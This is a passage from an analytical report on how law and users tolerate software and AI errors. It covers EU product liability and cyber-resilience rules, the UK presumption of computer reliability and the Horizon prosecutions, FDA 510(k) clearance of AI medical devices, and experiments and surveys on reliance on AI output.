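Since 1985 European law has made producers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't negligent. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

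Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can order the producer to hand over evidence, and if the producer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Producers can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability. They also remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. According to the directive's preamble, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens the defence that users were told to check the output.

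However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses don't count. If Mortenson's bid had gone wrong in Munich in 2027, the company couldn't have claimed under the directive, and the outcome would have depended on German contract law, which is stricter than Washington's about standard terms between businesses. The same would be true for the invented office whose summarising tool leaves out a contract's exception.

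Some of the directive's provisions also reflect part of the case for disclaimers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software component can agree not to reclaim compensation from that company. Producers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence under certain conditions.

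Because it is a directive, each member state must write it into national law, and the deadline is also 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies without national legislation and covers the security of most software and connected devices. Manufacturers may not release a product with a known vulnerability that attackers could exploit, and they must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Companies that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the two laws take effect in stages.

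| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents, within 24 hours of learning of them |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws on product liability, which cover products placed on the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply to new products |

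Both laws contain an exemption for older products. Software already on the market stays under the old liability rules, and the main security requirements apply to an older product only if its maker substantially modifies it after December 2027. The duty to report covers old products too, so a company that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its ten-year-old program must now report it rather than keep it in an internal memo. The Cyber Resilience Act would not have required Timberline to tell anyone about its bug, however, because the bug produced an error for an honest user and gave attackers nothing to exploit.

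### The American position in 2026

The United States has no equivalent of either law. State contract law still governs most disputes over defective business software, and a company that limits its liability in clear terms can usually enforce those terms against another company. In March 2023 the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* called for legislation to stop software makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract, but Congress has not passed any.

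Americans who are physically injured by software have a better chance of compensation, particularly when the software is part of a car or another device that product liability law already covers. Lawsuits over AI output are now testing whether that law also covers software on its own.

American companies that sell in Europe will have to meet the European rules there. They may find it easier to build one product to the stricter standard, in which case American customers would get more secure software without any change in American law. Those customers wouldn't get the right to compensation, since a company can easily use different contracts in Europe and America.

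### How long each tolerance lasted, and what it cost

The federal government left car design largely to manufacturers for about two thirds of a century. According to the Federal Highway Administration's annual figures, 1.54 million people died on American roads from 1900 to 1966. Safer cars could have saved only some of them, and for much of that time nobody knew how to build such cars. The number of avoidable deaths is clearer for the final decade. Some manufacturers offered lap belts from 1956, but so few people used them that, by Kahane's estimate, safety technology saved only 115 lives in 1960. That year, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks. Each 10% reduction in risk from belts, stronger locks and padded dashboards would have saved about 2,800 lives a year.

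No one has kept a comparable count for software. The best-known study, done for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2002, estimated that inadequate software testing cost the United States up to $59.5 billion a year, with users bearing more than half. Better testing could feasibly have saved about $22 billion of that. The study extrapolated from surveys of a few industries, so its total is much less certain than a count of deaths. Shrinkwrap disclaimers had been common for about four decades when the EU acted, and they remain effective against American companies whose losses are purely financial.

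The timing probably differed partly because harm from cars was easier to count than harm from software. The police recorded nearly every road death, and Cornell's researchers could link deaths to particular parts of a car. When deaths began to climb, Congress had a figure that voters understood and a list of remedies. Software failures left no such record, and disclaimers helped keep it that way, because a customer who can recover only the licence fee has little reason to pay lawyers to find the memo.

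Old cars also eventually wore out. Kahane's vehicle index was still above 90 in 1975, nine years after the Act, but the exemption for existing cars covered fewer cars each time someone scrapped one. Software doesn't wear out, so a company can keep using a program from 2025 for as long as it has a computer that will run it.

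## Rules that took earlier reliability on trust: computer evidence and medical devices

The exemption in America's 1966 car safety law stopped mattering once the exempted cars were scrapped. Two other rules have no such end point, because they apply old assumptions about reliability to each new product, now including AI. Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Since 1976, American law has allowed most new medical devices onto the market because they resemble older ones.

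### From proof to presumption

Section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* kept computer printouts out of court unless the party relying on them could show that there was no reasonable ground to think misuse of the computer had made the statement inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. This test was easier to meet than it sounds, because prosecutors didn't need a computer expert. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted evidence from a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked.

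In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or came from people typing in wrong data, which section 69 did little to catch. It also thought computers were becoming too complicated to certify, and that someone who had merely received a printout could not vouch for the machine that produced it. The Law Gazette quotes its conclusion that the section "serves no useful purpose" and its belief that the new regime "would work fairly".

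Parliament repealed section 69 through the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, with effect from 2000. Courts fell back on an older presumption, quoted in Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers*, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". Judges had applied it to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. The presumption can be rebutted. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Records Evidence* (2017), evidence that the computer was faulty puts the burden back on whoever wants to rely on its output.

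Traffic lights are a poor model for software because their failures are usually visible to everyone, whereas the bug in the program that produced Mortenson's building bid appeared only when four conditions coincided. Christie, in *The Law Commission and section 69*, concluded that the Law Commission had misunderstood or misrepresented the sources it cited, and two of the three main experts confirmed that it had misrepresented them.

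Even if computers rarely go wrong, a criminal court still needs to know how often they are wrong in the kind of case that comes before it. Suppose an accounting system serves 10,000 shops (the numbers are invented). In a year, staff steal from 30 of them and the system correctly shows a shortfall. At 10 others, a bug creates a shortfall that doesn't exist. The system is right about 99.9% of the shops, so it would seem to be working properly. But investigators visit only the 40 shops with shortfalls, and at a quarter of those nobody has stolen anything.

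### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local branches, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. If the Post Office suspected a crime, it could investigate and prosecute the case itself, although it was also the supposed victim.

The lawyer Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that, under the presumption, the court accepted a shortfall reported by Horizon as real unless the defendant could show that the computer had not been operating correctly. This was hard to do because Fujitsu held the error logs and the defendant had only a terminal on the counter. Many defendants pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a charge of theft, so no court examined the software in their cases.

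Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters against the Post Office, the High Court examined the technical records and found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment in April 2021. But individual appeals were slow, and only about a hundred people had cleared their names when Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024. The Act quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without requiring appeals. It covered offences such as theft and false accounting allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018. Scotland passed its own Act.

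### Would section 69 have saved them?

The government has blamed the Post Office's conduct more than the presumption. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the government attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court.

The trial of Seema Misra supports this view. The Post Office prosecuted Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, for stealing £74,609. Her lawyers did what the presumption requires of a defendant by hiring a computer expert and arguing in court that Horizon was unreliable. The prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer in response. After hearing days of argument about the software, the jury convicted Misra in 2010, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. By then the presumption mattered little, but the jury lacked the record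 of bugs that the Post Office and Fujitsu had not disclosed.

Fujitsu's staff also kept making the kind of statement that section 69 had required before its repeal. Their standard witness statement, which the High Court examined in 2019, closely followed the section's wording. It declared that the system had been operating properly at all material times or that any fault had not affected the information in it. If section 69 had still been in force, the Post Office could have satisfied it with the standard statement it was already using.

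The Post Office also prosecuted users of Capture, a program it supplied to some branches on floppy disks in the 1990s, before Horizon and while section 69 still applied. In a March 2026 debate, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Lord Beamish said there were fewer than 30 such cases. The first was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The defendant had died, leaving a husband to wait for the result. These cases are a reason not to assume that repealing section 69 created the scandal, though they don't prove the section was useless, since the prosecution doesn't have to prove its case when a defendant pleads guilty.

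The presumption still did some harm of its own. Lawyers had to tell sub-postmasters who could not afford an expert that the court would believe the computer. The presumption also removed a routine occasion to ask how Fujitsu knew that Horizon worked. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall as a loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. The law did not permit this, but the presumption made it easier to get away with, because everyone in the courtroom started by assuming that the computer was right.

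A rule aimed at the actual failure would have required the prosecution to hand over its error records before trial. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) includes disclosure of such records and hearings on reliability in its advice to the government.

### Why the presumption is still there

Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024 but left the presumption unchanged. That April, the Conservative government said that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors because "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent" (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

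The Labour government that followed opened a call for evidence in January 2025 and closed it on 15 April. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summed up the existing law as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show it is not. The ministry wanted any reform to cover only what software generates, such as accounts like Horizon's, the results of fraud-detection programs, and AI output. Text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings would stay outside, because a device merely records them. (A breathalyser also has to calculate its reading, so the line is less clean than it looks.)

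Peers then tried to add a reform to the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) records the exchange of 11 February 2026, in which the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But the amendment would have restored something like section 69, and Levitt feared that having to prove that every phone and police database worked would bring the criminal courts to a standstill.

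In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a new version that met much of this objection. It abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, or if the court thought that nobody reasonably could. Otherwise, a party would have had to satisfy the court that the evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, read out a letter in which the minister described stricter practice abroad, according to Parallel Parliament. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory procedure for authentication. Arbuthnot pointed out that courts in these countries had not stopped working. The comparison is useful but loose, since French and German judges direct much more of the inquiry and don't depend on the defence to find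 an expert.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because Levitt preferred to act through the rules of court. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers after considering the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Those conditions, in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, concern business records and the accuracy of information that people enter into a machine. The Act expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set. So even if the committee adopts the draft, defendants will gain better procedure but still face the same presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment)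 (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June and mostly in force since 5 October, change nothing on computer evidence.

This looks more like lock-in than the original miscarriages do. The main argument against changing the rule is now that computers are everywhere, and they spread through criminal evidence during the 25 years when nobody had to show that they worked. Under a rule that required some proof, police forces and software suppliers would presumably have developed cheap ways to supply it. Instead, the ministry had to ask in its call for evidence whether enough qualified experts exist. The parties have also swapped sides. The Conservative government resisted a change in 2024, but in March 2026 the Conservative front bench told the Lords that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear", according to Parallel Parliament, while Labour ministers worried about the courts. Whoever is in office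 would have to find the money and court time for a change, which is close to what Pierson's account of institutions would predict.

But nobody has measured the cost of a rule like Chakrabarti's second version, under which most evidence would be admitted without challenge. If defendants rarely challenged evidence under that rule, the obstacle would be mostly imagined. If they challenged every phone record to gain time, Levitt would be right, and keeping the presumption for routine evidence would be reasonable acceptance.

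### Clearance by resemblance

American device law makes comparison with older products the test itself. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over medical devices in 1976, thousands of products were already in use, and it let most of them stay on sale without a review. It would have been unfair, and bad for patients, to hold up an improved version of a product that was itself on sale. So Congress also created a route for new devices that were enough like the old ones, now known by the number of its section in the statute, 510(k). It works like this:

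1. The manufacturer names an earlier device, called the predicate, that is legally on the market.
2. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
3. If its technology is also the same, the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent". If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions.
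4. The FDA clears the device, which can then serve as a predicate for the next one.

The highest-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval instead, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials.

A family of slings for treating urinary incontinence in women shows how a chain of predicates grows. Each sling is a strip of material that a surgeon places under the urethra to support it.

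| Device | Cleared | Predicate | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteGen | 1996 | Earlier surgical materials | Its maker recalled it in 1999 because it was eroding into patients' tissue |
| TVT | 1998 | ProteGen | Trials found it worked about as well as the older, more invasive operation, though some women suffered lasting complications |
| TVT Obturator | 2003 | TVT | Surgeons adopted it widely |
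| TVT Secur | 2005 | The two TVT slings above | Trials found it less effective than standard slings, and its maker stopped selling it in 2012 |

The recall of ProteGen did not affect the clearance of the devices that came after it. A device's resemblance to its predicate also did little to predict how well it would perform. TVT did well in trials although its predicate had failed, while TVT Secur did badly despite years of evidence behind its predicates.

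Some chains are very long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 183 later devices to Mersilene, a mesh sold before 1976. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. The FDA had no public safety data on two of these because they predated the law, and its database lacked the legally required summaries for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results and contained no clinical data. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the public can see, but a surgeon choosing a mesh couldn't have checked.

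Devices can also get worse over a long chain of comparisons without anyone noticing. If a device injures 2% of patients and each of the next five generations is a fifth worse than the one before, the rates run 2%, 2.4%, 2.9%, 3.5%, 4.1% and 5%. A trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 21,000 patients in each group to detect the first step, from 2% to 2.4%, and no company would run one. Comparing the sixth device directly with the first would take only about 600 in each group. Nothing in particular makes each generation worse, and competition may well make it better, but comparing each device only with the previous one can't distinguish gradual decline from gradual improvement.

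### The panel that wanted to start again

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route. Its committee reported in July 2011 that the route could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device, because nobody had systematically assessed the devices at the start of most chains. It recommended that the FDA design a new process instead of trying to repair the existing one. The committee said it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe, but it considered clearance poor evidence of whether they were safe.

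The FDA replied the same day. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency did not think the process should be eliminated, though it was open to proposals for improving it. The FDA has kept to that position. Since 2019 it has allowed, but not required, makers of some well-understood products to meet fixed performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate.

There was a serious case for keeping the 510(k) route. In a 2010 industry-supported survey, device companies put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. If every modest improvement cost three times as much, companies would make fewer of them. A strict test that applied only to new products could then leave patients with worse devices, because hospitals would keep using older ones that were still legal.

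### What recalls can and can't show

Kadakia and colleagues tested one consequence of the rule in *JAMA* in 2023. They studied 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were the subject of a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA uses that class when there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious injury or death. They could identify the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to lead to a device with a Class I recall as matched predicates that had never had one.

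This is the best evidence that faults pass from one device to the next, but it may have another explanation. A manufacturer often names its own previous model as the predicate. If the company has weak quality control, both models may be recalled for unrelated faults. In that case, a ban on recalled predicates would only make the company cite another manufacturer's device. The study also doesn't show how many of the later devices would have failed a clinical trial.

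Other comparisons of the two routes appear to contradict each other. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices with 510(k) clearance. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,556 devices and found that 97% of those recalled had 510(k) clearance. Yet a device with full premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall. The 510(k) route's large share of recalls mostly reflects how many devices take it. Premarket approval is for devices like pacemakers, where a fault can kill, so its higher recall rate doesn't mean that trials make devices worse.

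*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites contrary figures. Among the companies responsible for most device recalls, recalls of devices cleared through 510(k) amounted to 17.8% of clearances, while recalls of devices with premarket approval amounted to 1.6% of approvals. But the second figure is based on 19,139 premarket approvals over 21 years, and the systematic review reports only 217 original applications between 2003 and 2007. Most of the 19,139 must therefore be approved changes to existing devices, and counting each change as a new device makes the recall rate for premarket approval look very small.

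Most cleared devices are never recalled. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 6.2% of 3,194 products, and Class I recalls for 0.3%. A low recall rate is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed the faults, and people are more likely to notice a leaking implant than a scan that a program misread.

### Where the rule itself holds reliability down

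In the Horizon cases, honest disclosure could have prevented most of the damage without any change in the law. Honest conduct helps less with devices, because the statute lets the FDA ask only for information it needs to judge equivalence. A reviewer who thinks a new infusion pump ought to be safer than one from 1998 can't refuse clearance on that ground. A predicate becomes ineligible if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, but most recalls are voluntary and don't affect its eligibility. In draft guidance in September 2023, the FDA advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved design-related recalls, but it could not forbid their use.

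Congress meant the loosest part of this arrangement to be temporary. Some high-risk devices of types that predated 1976 could use the 510(k) route until the FDA required full approval for them. More than 25 years later, the FDA was still clearing devices this way. According to the systematic review, it considered 342 such submissions between 2003 and 2007 and cleared 228.

The FDA can take one type of device at a time off this path by moving it to a higher risk class. It did so with mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs such as the bladder drop out of place. It first warned about complications in 2008, required full approval in 2016, and in 2019 ordered the last manufacturers to stop selling mesh for repair through the vagina, because they had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. The lock-in therefore isn't absolute, but undoing it for mesh took eleven years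 from the first warning, and many women were injured.

### AI devices with ancestors that were not AI

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* reports that by March 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 878 AI-enabled devices in its middle risk class alone. The FDA's public list of all AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025. Nearly all of them came through the 510(k) pathway, and most read medical images.

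In a 2023 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the task the software performed also often changed along the chain of predicates. They found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

The evidence behind these clearances is thin. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, about half of the devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, and a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials, and fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women.

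*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to its recall database in November 2024. Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, about the same rate as for plastic surgery products, though the two rates cover different periods. The study counted each pairing of a device and a recall as one event, so those 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls per device.

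That last result fits the complaint that the rule lets untested products through. However, devices from publicly traded companies also had more recalls. Big companies have more customers to find faults and more lawyers to insist on reporting them, so a recall may be a sign of closer monitoring. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a paper on a tool for predicting recalls, reports that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the strongest predictor, and presents this as independent confirmation. But it used the same dataset, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

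The 510(k) route can also carry a strict standard from one device to the next. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. There was no predicate, so the company had to use a separate process for new types of device, and it tested the program on 900 patients. The FDA then required clinical performance data for later devices of that type. When the maker of a competing program, EyeArt, sought clearance in 2020 with IDx-DR as the predicate, it too had run a prospective trial. The standard for later devices therefore depends largely on what the FDA requires of the first, and AI products that used ordinary software as a predicate were never reviewed as the first of their type.

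In January 2026 the FDA reduced the number of programs it reviews. Since 2016 the law has excluded some software that advises health professionals from device regulation, provided it doesn't analyse images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this exclusion narrowly and treated a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A program that reads a patient's notes and proposes one antibiotic could now reach hospitals without clearance. The change doesn't affect the image-reading programs that make up most of the FDA's list.

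The change may be sensible. A doctor who would have been shown three antibiotics, two of them plainly wrong, loses nothing by seeing only the third. But the exemption depends on whether the doctor *can* check the advice, and a busy doctor who has seen 500 good recommendations may not check it. The FDA could reverse this policy without going to Congress, since it is only guidance, but it would need a reason. Malfunction reports might provide one, though companies don't have to send them to the FDA for exempt products.

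## Experiments and surveys on how much error AI users accept

Psychologists were studying whether people check machines, and what they do after catching a mistake, long before the FDA relied on doctors to check software's advice. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two opposite failures in 1997: misuse, when people rely on a machine too much, and disuse, when they rely on it too little. Some of the best-known experiments since then have studied disuse.

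### How people react to an error they have seen

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school students would do. Participants could tie their bonus to their own forecasts or to those of a more accurate statistical model. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

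This is the opposite of growing tolerance. If everyone reacted to chatbots this way, the danger would be the one Gans describes, that people give up on a tool and never find out it has improved.

Later experiments found limits to this aversion. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people used an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A year later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described "algorithm appreciation", a tendency to give advice more weight when it seemed to come from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the earlier aversion, since Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Both situations apply to chatbots, because users can rewrite anything a chatbot produces and don't notice many of its errors.

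Most of this research used simple tools that made a single prediction or picked one of a few answers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool and randomly assigned each person to see one, three or five failures among them. Each participant then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The experimenters drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid exactly what an attempt is worth to them.

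| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of an attempt if the tool keeps failing at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Seeing more errors made people only slightly less willing to pay. The value of an attempt fell by 20 cents between the top and bottom rows, while the average bid fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, which may explain why even the most reliable tool attracted low bids. If they expected to get the instructions wrong 40% of the time, that would account for the average bid of $0.27 for that tool, but it would also imply a bid of $0.15 after five failures, well below the $0.21 they offered.

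Cutting failures from three in ten to one in ten made an attempt worth 10 cents more, but participants raised their bids by only 3 cents. Someone with a settled opinion of AI may be right to change it only a little after ten examples. But if buyers generally respond this weakly, a vendor gains little from improving, and the threat of losing customers, which keeps firms careful in Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, would be weak. However, the participants had no second tool to compare, and buyers choosing between two might notice reliability more.

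Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to deter people more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. They found no significant difference in bids, which averaged $0.23 after failures on easy tasks and $0.25 after failures on hard ones. They had planned the sample to detect a gap of about 5 cents, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Failures on easy tasks did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones.

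### Doubting an answer, checking it and using it

What people say about AI can differ in this way from how they use it because trust is distinct from reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues treat trust as a state of mind and reliance as an action. For example, someone with a deadline may use an answer they don't trust.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review earlier studies to examine how users respond to AI systems that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant. They ask whether users become sceptical of an answer, whether they verify it, and whether they rely on it anyway. Their main finding is that researchers have seldom measured these responses together. Of the 18 studies they list, all looked at reliance, six at verification and two at scepticism, but none looked at all three. Very few involved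 an organisation's real chatbot. It is therefore impossible to say what share of an airline's customers doubt a wrong answer about refunds, or how many of those who doubt it go on to check.

The review provides evidence on the disclaimers that the Behavioural Insights Team worried about in 2025. In one experiment, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, some with the standard warning that it can make mistakes and some without. The warning made no significant difference to how much of ChatGPT's advice they took. In another experiment, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they read, so measuring only scepticism would have made the information seem effective.

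Other methods worked better. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Telling people where a system tends to fail helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. Explanations could backfire by making people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people judge it.

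These results make it risky to blame habituation whenever users ignore a warning. The medical students may have stopped noticing the message after months of seeing it, or it may never have been useful, since it applies equally to every answer and doesn't indicate which one to check. If the warning never made them more vigilant, habituation can't explain why they ignored it.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Some of this must be reasonable, since a suggested subject line for an email doesn't need careful checking. But over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Half felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it, which resembles the pressure in Hila's theory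 of why people stop checking.

### Standards at work and in private life

A sensible user should be stricter when mistakes have worse consequences. Besanson and Todeschini (2026) tested this in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, using a September 2024 survey of English speakers in four countries. They asked how important accurate output from AI tools was, first for work and then for private life. Of the 300 people in the sample, 170 answered both questions.

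| Importance of accuracy | At work | In private life |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely important" | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| "Very" or "extremely important" | 67.0% | 32.9% |

The gap is large, and the same people answered both questions, so it doesn't reflect a difference between two groups. Twenty-nine people gave the top rating only to work, and three gave it only to private life. This fits reasonable acceptance, because a wrong figure in a client's accounts usually does more harm than a poor film recommendation. People who had adapted to errors out of habit alone would have less reason to rate the two differently.

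Besanson and Todeschini predicted that people who relied more on AI at work would be stricter about accuracy there than in private. They found the reverse, and suggest that heavy users may have become comfortable with occasional errors. That would be an early sign of growing tolerance, but the result has another possible explanation. They measured whether people were stricter at work than in private life, so someone who relies on AI all day and has come to expect accuracy everywhere would score the same as someone who has stopped caring about it anywhere. They also ran the survey only once, so they can't tell whether reliance lowered people's standards or people with relaxed standards chose to rely on AI.

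The respondents rated how important accuracy was, but their ratings do not establish what error rate they would accept. Besanson and Todeschini did not define accuracy for them, so one person may have pictured a perfect answer and another an answer that needed only light editing.

The survey also bears on switching costs. Only 15% of respondents said that losing AI tools would significantly affect their work, while 34% said that losing AI apps would significantly affect their private lives. The second question gave navigation apps as an example, so much of that dependence may have little to do with chatbots. Still, the result shows that people can depend more on AI in their private lives, where they demand less of it, than at work.

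### What happened to developers' trust

Programmers are the best-documented group of users because Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, surveys them every year. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, while opinions of the tools worsened. The figures below for trust and opinion come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

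| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | question changed |
| Have a favourable view of using them | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% | question changed |
| Distrust it | 30% | 46% | question changed |

Much of the sharp drop in 2025 probably comes from a change in who answered the question about trust. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question about use, and about 37,600 of them used AI tools. The question about trust received 37,302 answers, so it seems only users saw it. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so nearly all non-users answered it too. People who avoid AI tools are unlikely to trust them, so adding their answers would have lowered the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

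The published figures allow a rough correction. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025. Daily users were 47% of respondents and weekly users 18%, so the two groups accounted for about 28 of the 33 percentage points of trust. The remaining 4 or so came from occasional users and non-users, but the split is unknown. Trust among all users in 2025 was therefore between 36%, if none of those remaining points came from occasional users, and 42%, if all of them did. That is a fall of 1 to 7 points, compared with the 10 points in the table.

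The fall in favourable views may be even smaller. In 2024 the number of answers matched the number of people who used AI tools or planned to. In 2025 the 16% who neither used AI tools nor planned to also answered. If none of them had a favourable view, the favourable share among everyone else was 71%, almost the same as the year before.

Even after these corrections, use rose by 17 points in a year but trust did not rise, although the models had improved. Some of the new users had presumably waited because they were sceptical, which would also lower average trust. In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. By the definition used here, developers who find and fix such errors are not tolerating them, even if they keep using the tool.

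In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced its question about accuracy with a choice between statements.

| Statement chosen in 2026 | Share |
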